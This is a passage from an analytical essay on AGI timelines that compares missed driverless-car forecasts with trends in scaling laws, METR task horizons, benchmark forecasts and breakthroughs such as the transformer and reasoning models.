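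Waymo, now the largest American operator, was open to the public in 14 cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, using the state regulator's data. That is about 51,000 a day, or a twentieth of the million a day that Waymo once had in mind for 2022.

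Even a forecast based on Waymo's actual growth seems to have been too optimistic. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected that the same growth would bring them to a million by early 2026. Around that time, Waymo reported driving just over 4 million miles a week. A million rides would have averaged about four miles each, including miles driven without a passenger, and Hubbard finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

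Tesla is smaller but growing quickly. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026 and a million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, though a registered car may not be carrying riders, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

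In China, Baidu (2026) says that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. A rival, Pony.ai, had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September and plans to have 3,500 by the end of the year, though it still loses money, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Pony.ai may well meet that target because it involves building and deploying cars that already work, whereas Brin and Musk were giving dates for cars that did not work yet.

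### The long tail of rare cases

Most driving is repetitive. Lane markings, traffic lights and braking cars appear on nearly every trip, so developers collect thousands of examples within weeks. Developers struggle with the many situations that are each rare, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations by how often they occur.

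A hypothetical example shows how the long tail of rare situations misleads a forecaster. Suppose that 10 kinds of situation each occur once in 1,000 miles, 100 kinds once in 10,000 miles, 1,000 kinds once in 100,000 miles, and 10,000 kinds once in a million miles. Each group produces one surprise per 100 miles, so a new car meets a surprise every 25 miles. Suppose also that developers can fix any kind of situation after seeing it a few times. Several thousand miles of driving are enough to fix the 10 most common kinds, which raises the distance between surprises to 33 miles. Ten times as much driving raises it to 50 miles, and another tenfold increase raises it to 100.

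The developers in this example never meet a generalisation barrier, but each step takes ten times as much effort as the one before. Anyone who extrapolates from the first few months will predict a date that is far too early. A system that generalises well avoids much of this effort because it can handle kinds of situations it has never seen. People do this routinely, which is why a teenager can learn to drive with the 20 hours of practice that LeCun mentions.

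Operators still run into rare situations they haven't prepared for. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped where they were, as FintecDaily (2026) reports in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. With signals out across a whole district, so many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind.

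On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan, probably because of a system fault. China then stopped issuing new permits, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that it had resumed by late July. Cars that share a computer system can fail on the same evening for the same reason, which would hardly ever happen to a hundred human drivers.

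### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Developers can't easily tell from test drives when a car has become good enough. If a car has a probability p of failing in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs the car to drive so far without a failure that a car with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn has to be about 3, so the distance needed is about 3/p miles.

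A flawless run over the 60 miles of DARPA's 2007 course would have shown only that the car failed less than once every 20 miles. Finishing the course was an achievement, but it gave almost no information about rare failures.

Fortune (2016) reports 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles of driving a year, or one death per 94 million miles. Three times that distance, driven without a death, is 281 million miles. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, used slightly different inputs and reached 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

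Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer. The random error in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within a fifth at 95 per cent confidence requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale. Paddock noted at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

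Waymo instead drove most of its miles in service. By June 2026 it had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, so at 4 million a week it must have passed the RAND figure that summer, ten years after the study. But the formula requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. With one death, the distance needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 444 million miles.

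The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but Waymo keeps updating its software, and an update can introduce new faults. Comparing Waymo with the national death rate assumes similar roads, but that rate also covers rural highways, where Waymo has little experience.

### Which changes of method helped

The cars of 2007 relied heavily on rules that engineers had written by hand. Such rules work well in common situations but badly in the long tail of rare ones, because each exception needs a new rule that may conflict with older ones. Neural networks made the cars much better at recognising pedestrians and vehicles. The network that convinced most researchers of this won an image-recognition contest within weeks of Brin's forecast in 2012, so his forecast is very unlikely to have relied on it.

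Developers later used neural networks to choose the car's actions as well. Such a network is called a learned driving policy. In 2018 Waymo researchers reported that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough to train one by imitation. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the examples contained little about how to recover from drifting, and the policy failed to generalise to such situations. The researchers supplied the missing experience by adding artificial disturbances to the examples, including some that ended in collisions, and the trained car drove better.

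Simulation extends the same idea, since a developer can replay one rare event thousands of times with small changes. Waymo's simulated cars covered about 2.5 billion miles in 2016, far more than its real cars did. Pony.ai also uses billions of virtual miles to practise rare cases, according to finanzen.at's *Pony AI* (2026). But simulation helps only with situations that the developers have anticipated or the models they use have generated.

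In 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on video. Teslarati reports that the version Tesla was introducing in 2026 has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones.

Simulation was ordinary engineering that companies could plan and pay for. But none of the forecasts in the table included a date for inventing the learning methods, several of which came from research outside the car industry. Musk's 2019 forecast did rely on neural networks and data from customers' cars, but Tesla kept using hand-written driving code for about five more years.

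This gives some support to the bursty view, though no single breakthrough put driverless cars on the roads. Waymo's 2020 service came before the largest models and depended on costly sensors, detailed maps and remote staff. A critic in 2015 would have been right to say that the cars still needed new ideas, but wrong to add that nobody could expect them within ten years.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

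The largest comparison is Waymo's own, covering those 271 million miles in five cities. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, it reports 82 per cent fewer, which implies about 185 instead of 1,026. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

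Waymo chose the method, so independent checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, though Waymo did not open its service there to the public until 2025.

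*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that also found fewer insurance claims, with 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier study of 7.1 million miles that found a 55 per cent reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries. The estimates vary partly because Waymo's advantage tends to be greater in more serious crashes.

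The evidence is strong for the places where Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) notes that those are urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the figures are little evidence of how its cars would drive on a country lane in snow.

Tesla's evidence is much thinner. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) describes the company's first safety report, which covers 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October 2026. Tesla counts no crashes with injuries, and by its own estimate human drivers would have had nine. If that estimate is right, a car no safer than a person would have a chance of e^(−9), or about one in 8,000, of achieving such a record.

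Other figures are less favorable to Tesla. Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles in 2025, with safety monitors on board. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues from federal data that Tesla's crashes have since grown faster than its mileage. Those counts include minor crashes, so a high count could still mean few injuries. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about one-ninetieth of the distance the 3/p formula requires.

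### How far the comparison with AGI holds

AI agents face a similar gap between a good demonstration and dependable work. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time. To finish 90 per cent of such jobs without an error, it needs to get 99.9 per cent of the steps right, so it must remove nine-tenths of its errors. Those errors are likely to be in unusual cases. Measured time horizons are accordingly shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent.

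In much software work, however, mistakes are easier to correct than in driving. A program that fails its tests can be rewritten before anyone uses it, whereas a car cannot try a junction several times and keep the best result. If each attempt at a program has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97 per cent, and a reliable test can identify it. This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but a model that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time.

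Defenders of AGI timetables can also blame the delay to driverless cars on law and hardware, which would matter less for software, but the law explains little of Tesla's delay in Texas. The state passed a law allowing cars without a human driver in 2017, and Tesla did not run such a service there until 2026. Regulators did slow the industry elsewhere. China suspended permits, and Teslarati notes that California's rules still require a safety monitor in Tesla's cars there.

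Hardware costs explain the slow spread of driverless cars better than they explain the missed dates. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Musk rejected radar and lidar as too expensive and unnecessary, according to Boshouwers in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. Every new taxi needs its own sensors, whereas a finished AI model can serve many customers from existing data centres. AGI could therefore spread much faster than driverless cars have, but that would not bring forward the date when somebody first gets it to work.

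Waymo could also make its problem smaller in a way AGI developers cannot. It began in sunny suburbs with wide roads and added harder places later. An AI company can likewise start with a narrow product, such as a programming assistant, but a system that works only in chosen fields is not AGI, so the company eventually has to deal with the fields it left out.

Few office jobs demand as much reliability as driving, where people travel 94 million miles for each death. An AI system could match an ordinary accountant and still make the same mistakes an ordinary accountant makes. If driverless cars are a guide, dates for AI should slip most in work such as surgical planning and air-traffic control, where a rare error can kill. They should slip least in programming and mathematics, where a machine can often check the answer before anyone relies on it.

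## Scaling laws and task horizons as evidence of steady progress

When Brin and Musk gave dates for the driverless car, they had working prototypes but no measured trend leading to it. AI developers have several such trends. LLMs make fewer errors in predicting text at a regular rate as computing power grows, and the length of task they can complete has doubled every few months. If progress towards AGI is steady, it should show in these trends.

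### Fitting a scaling law

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

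A scaling law is a formula that predicts this loss from a model's size, the amount of training data and the compute, meaning the total computation used in training. The simplest version is L = E + aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute and E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Researchers fit E, a and b to the losses of models they have already trained.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and their final losses are 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30, and the second lowered it by 0.21, or 70 per cent as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 70 per cent as much as the one before, the remaining reductions add up to 0.49. The loss then approaches a floor of 1.70 and follows the formula L = 1.70 + C^(−0.155), where C is the number of units of compute.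 The developer can use this formula to predict a loss of about 1.82 for a model with a million units before paying for the hardware.

The losses are invented, but the exponent is realistic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) reports fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which together imply about 0.15 for compute.

OpenAI made a prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, the company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main training run began, it used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The finished model's loss matched the prediction almost exactly. This is the closest parallel in AI to what Fermi did with his small stack of graphite.

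### From loss to abilities

Fermi knew that a k above 1 meant a chain reaction, but nobody knows what abilities come with a loss of 1.82. OpenAI also used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on some programming problems. But the GPT-4 technical report also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. The test asked whether a losing bet had been a sensible decision. GPT-4 got nearly all the answers right, although extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a poor score.

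The gap remained in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45.

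Pachocki writes that a model scoring about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. His curve could help a planner estimate when a model will reach 0.70, but not whether that model will be able to learn a new job.

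The curve also doesn't show improvements that users noticed. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew from minutes to hours long. The curve doesn't reflect this because, as Pachocki acknowledges, reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

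From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss falls steeply, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Some of the curve's shape may be an artefact, since thezvi reports doubts about a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and about the small amount of test data. Microsoft has since scored its own base model at 0.819 on the same test, close to one of OpenAI's recent models, which gives outsiders at least one direct comparison. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from researchers at Google DeepMind that a low score does not prove accuracy.

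### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI models can do, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid human timing for 29 per cent of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

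METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an AI agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

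| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The readings up to Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last reading comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as cited in a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

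METR originally estimated that task horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Faisal gives the November figure as about 3.6 months. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which a planner would expect to end in 2030 at the slowest of these rates and in 2028 at the fastest.

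The horizon estimates also depend on METR's choices. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, though none of these models had changed. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, which is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

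A shortage of hard tasks was a bigger problem. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but the figures for how long they take humans are also estimates.

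Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they reanalysed the data. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that range, so it exaggerates how much the models improved. The rise since o1 is not exaggerated in this way, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that it looks exponential.

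### Why 80 per cent horizons are shorter

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. At 80 per cent, the left side of the fitted curve's formula is ln 4, or 1.39, so the horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than at 50 per cent. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.4. With β this low, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third, so tasks must be far shorter for the model to succeed four times out of five. The same curve would put its 95 per cent horizon at about two minutes.

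The curve is this flat because human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not help with the tasks it always failed, so something other than length caused those failures. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, makes the related point that the curve describes results without explaining how a model's reasoning fails.

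Reliability has still improved. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours, so it could usually complete tasks that Opus 4.5 had completed about half the time a few months earlier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results. The points have no meaning outside the index, but Epoch can add new tests as models master the old ones. Epoch finds that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year and no later model has led for much more than three months.

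The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's figures of September 2026. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own rate. The agreement makes it less likely that the trend is a quirk of METR's tasks. But both measures rely mainly on questions with checkable answers, so they could both miss the same thing.

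The trend may also be less smooth than a fitted line suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### Bets on and against the trend

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted the data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens up to an inflection point and then levels off. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though they cautioned that the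 comparison was not rigorous.

METR responds to such fits by noting that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously. A sigmoid is at half its maximum at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months after that point in this fit, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. The curve therefore had to level off below about four and a half hours. METR had already published a longer horizon than that for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's list of models ended just before Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out within days of the paper's date, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite. The wide interval around that estimate left some doubt, which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since removed.

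Ge and colleagues had said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They also had a better argument than the single sigmoid. They modelled ability as a base model's skill multiplied by its reasoning skill, each with its own S-curve. A series of such curves can look exponential as long as each new one starts before the last flattens, so anyone who extrapolates the total assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming. The models of 2026 refute the early plateau but not this account of where the growth came from.

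In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the Wharton forecast first in a list of plateaus that people announced too early. The list also includes years of official forecasts that solar power was about to stop accelerating. He chose these forecasts because they failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts succeed.

Forecasting contests with questions fixed in advance give a fairer record. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). When the forecasts were made, the best model scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the best model reached 50.3. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent and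 the best model reached 67.5. They came closer on two tests of computer vision, and on one of those progress was slower than they expected.

Forecasters also underestimated the chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, put the chance at 8 per cent by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sharper jumps, said at least 16 per cent. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, people with strong forecasting records gave an average of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, but only by a factor of two, because that was the ratio of their probabilities.

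Later trend forecasts have also been too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon in September 2026 at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had expected a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. But some forecasts have been too fast. Naam points out that the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, had AI completing tasks of several months by now, whereas METR finds about a week.

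On tests with a clear score, informed people have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it, which is nearly the reverse of the driverless-car record. The comparison is uneven, though, because Musk was forecasting a finished service, while Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting only test scores.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR says most jobs are not like this, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also compares the time humans take on its tasks to that of a new hire or a freelancer, since an expert who knows the project would often be much faster.

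Naam argues that these differences make the trend misleading. He calculates from data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI that, on real research work, models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Others have used the ECI to project horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

OpenAI's figures support him on the 80 per cent horizon but less so on the 50 per cent one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026 the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A rough fit of METR's formula to those four numbers gives a 50 per cent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to over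 two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. This is only an indication, because the fit uses just two bands of task length. But it suggests that agents at OpenAI are attempting longer work with some success while remaining about as unreliable on short jobs, much as driverless cars could handle ordinary streets long before they could handle rare cases.

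METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. That answers the charge that only programming is improving, but it doesn't cover work that can't be scored automatically. METR's November update tried to measure some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

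### How long the inputs can keep growing

Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the past doublings will continue. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report of April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues accept that scaling laws have been regular and that trends in compute are informative. But they find that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. They want monitoring that can detect a break in a trend, and they suggest events that should make planners reconsider, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks by itself. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would go from one week to three by about the spring of 2027.

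Spending is the input whose growth is most certain to slow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on hardware this year would spend about $1 trillion five years from now and $15 trillion eight years from now, roughly half of annual US GDP.

Progress would continue, however, even if spending stopped growing. By their estimate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, instead of 11.25-fold. If the horizon keeps its present relation to effective compute, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to a little over six months. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would lengthen to two years. The actual slowdown would probably fall between these two, because researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

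Reinforcement learning has its own limit. While it used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could increase that share tenfold without buying much hardware, but not once the share is large. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

METR also spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Even if METR is right, a year is much shorter than the period most plans for AGI have to cover.

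### Could a smooth curve hide a missing ability?

If a tenth of METR's tasks at every length needed an ability that models lacked entirely, no model could score above 90 per cent, so there would be no 95 per cent horizon. The 50 per cent horizon would be the length at which a model solved 56 per cent of the remaining tasks, which would make it about a third shorter with Opus 4.5's slope. It would stay a third shorter however much the model improved on those remaining tasks, so the doubling time would not change. The 50 per cent horizon could therefore keep growing smoothly without any progress on the missing ability.

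The curve can be evidence against some versions of the gated view. If long tasks needed the missing ability more often than short ones, growth in task horizons should have slowed as models reached longer tasks. Someone who believed in 2023 that LLMs needed a new kind of memory to keep work coherent for more than an hour would have expected this slowdown. Horizons have since grown from minutes to about a week, so either the models acquired the missing ability along the way or week-long checkable tasks never required it.

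Progress in judgement is harder to forecast because METR has only begun to measure it. None of the tests that AI designed in November was useful, but one result can't show a trend. Scores on MATH were also very low in 2021, and a year later they were above 50 per cent. If METR repeats the exercise with each new generation of models and useful designs begin to appear, forecasters will have a trend to extrapolate. If none appear while the task horizon grows from weeks to months, that will support the gated view, which has mostly lacked this kind of evidence.

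## The transformer and reasoning models as evidence of bursts

The trends in prediction error and task length look smooth, but researchers had to invent the methods that sustained them. Two that stand out are the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, and the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. If progress comes in bursts, inventions like these should account for much of it, and the trends should jump or bend when one arrives.

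### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. The most common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. Any information the network needs from the first word of a 1,000-word passage has to survive 999 updates. Each update also depends on the result of the previous one, so the network has to take 1,000 steps in sequence, no matter how many processors are available.

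*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the running summary and kept only a method called attention, which lets each word draw information directly from other words. Its model, the transformer, computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To score one word against another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then raises e to the power of each score, divides each result by their sum to get weights, and takes the weighted average of the values.

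In Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", suppose "pen" scores 2 against "box" and 0 against two other words. "Box" then gets 79 per cent of the weight and the others just under 11 per cent each, so most of what the network adds to its representation of "pen" comes from "box". Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values until such mixtures help predict the text.

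During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can do this for all 1,000 words at once. That means computing up to a million scores, but graphics chips can do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues tested the design mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 from English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and training took much less time. The greater benefit came later, when companies could train a single network on thousands of chips at once.

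Few people expected the transformer. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent translation models since 2014, and Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's inventors, suspected that attention would work better alone. His 2016 experiments on short texts were promising, but his collaborators did not want to continue them, and his father, who also worked on language technology, doubted the idea. OpenAI built its first GPT on a transformer in 2018, and ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022. A forecaster in 2017 therefore had five years' warning of ChatGPT, but only if they could pick the transformer out from many other new designs.

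### How reasoning models use extra time

An LLM does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it must solve the problem within that amount. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it use each step to work out the next, which turns a hard problem into a series of easier ones. Working for longer also gives the model a chance to catch mistakes. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, repairing four out of five of its errors raises its chance of a correct 20-step solution from 36 per cent to 82 per cent.

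Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. A model can learn to check its work and abandon dead ends without being shown how, because attempts that do so succeed more often and training reinforces them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. One of its models learned without human examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training, while its solutions grew longer.

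OpenAI had released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that on the same contest its ordinary model, GPT-4o, scored 12 per cent and the full o1 scored 74 per cent. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83 per cent. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI allowed the model more thinking time, but each gain required several times as much computation as the last.

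Reasoning models combine methods that were already public. Google researchers had shown by January 2022 that large LLMs solve more problems when they write out their steps, and in March 2022 another team trained a model on its own successful solutions. Some people expected the combination to work. Noam Brown, whose poker programs had played far better with extra time to think, announced in July 2023 that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He said that if the work succeeded, it might produce LLMs a thousand times better than GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview 14 months later, and the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad followed within another ten months. An outsider in 2023 could have named the next important method, but would have struggled to say whether it was one year away or five.

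### How much of the progress came from a few ideas

Genewein and colleagues assume that better algorithms triple effective compute each year, mostly through many small changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much such changes contribute by removing them. They replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as the method for recording word order or the procedure for adjusting parameters, with older versions one at a time. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

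Most swaps made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from all of the changes together was 7.9-fold.

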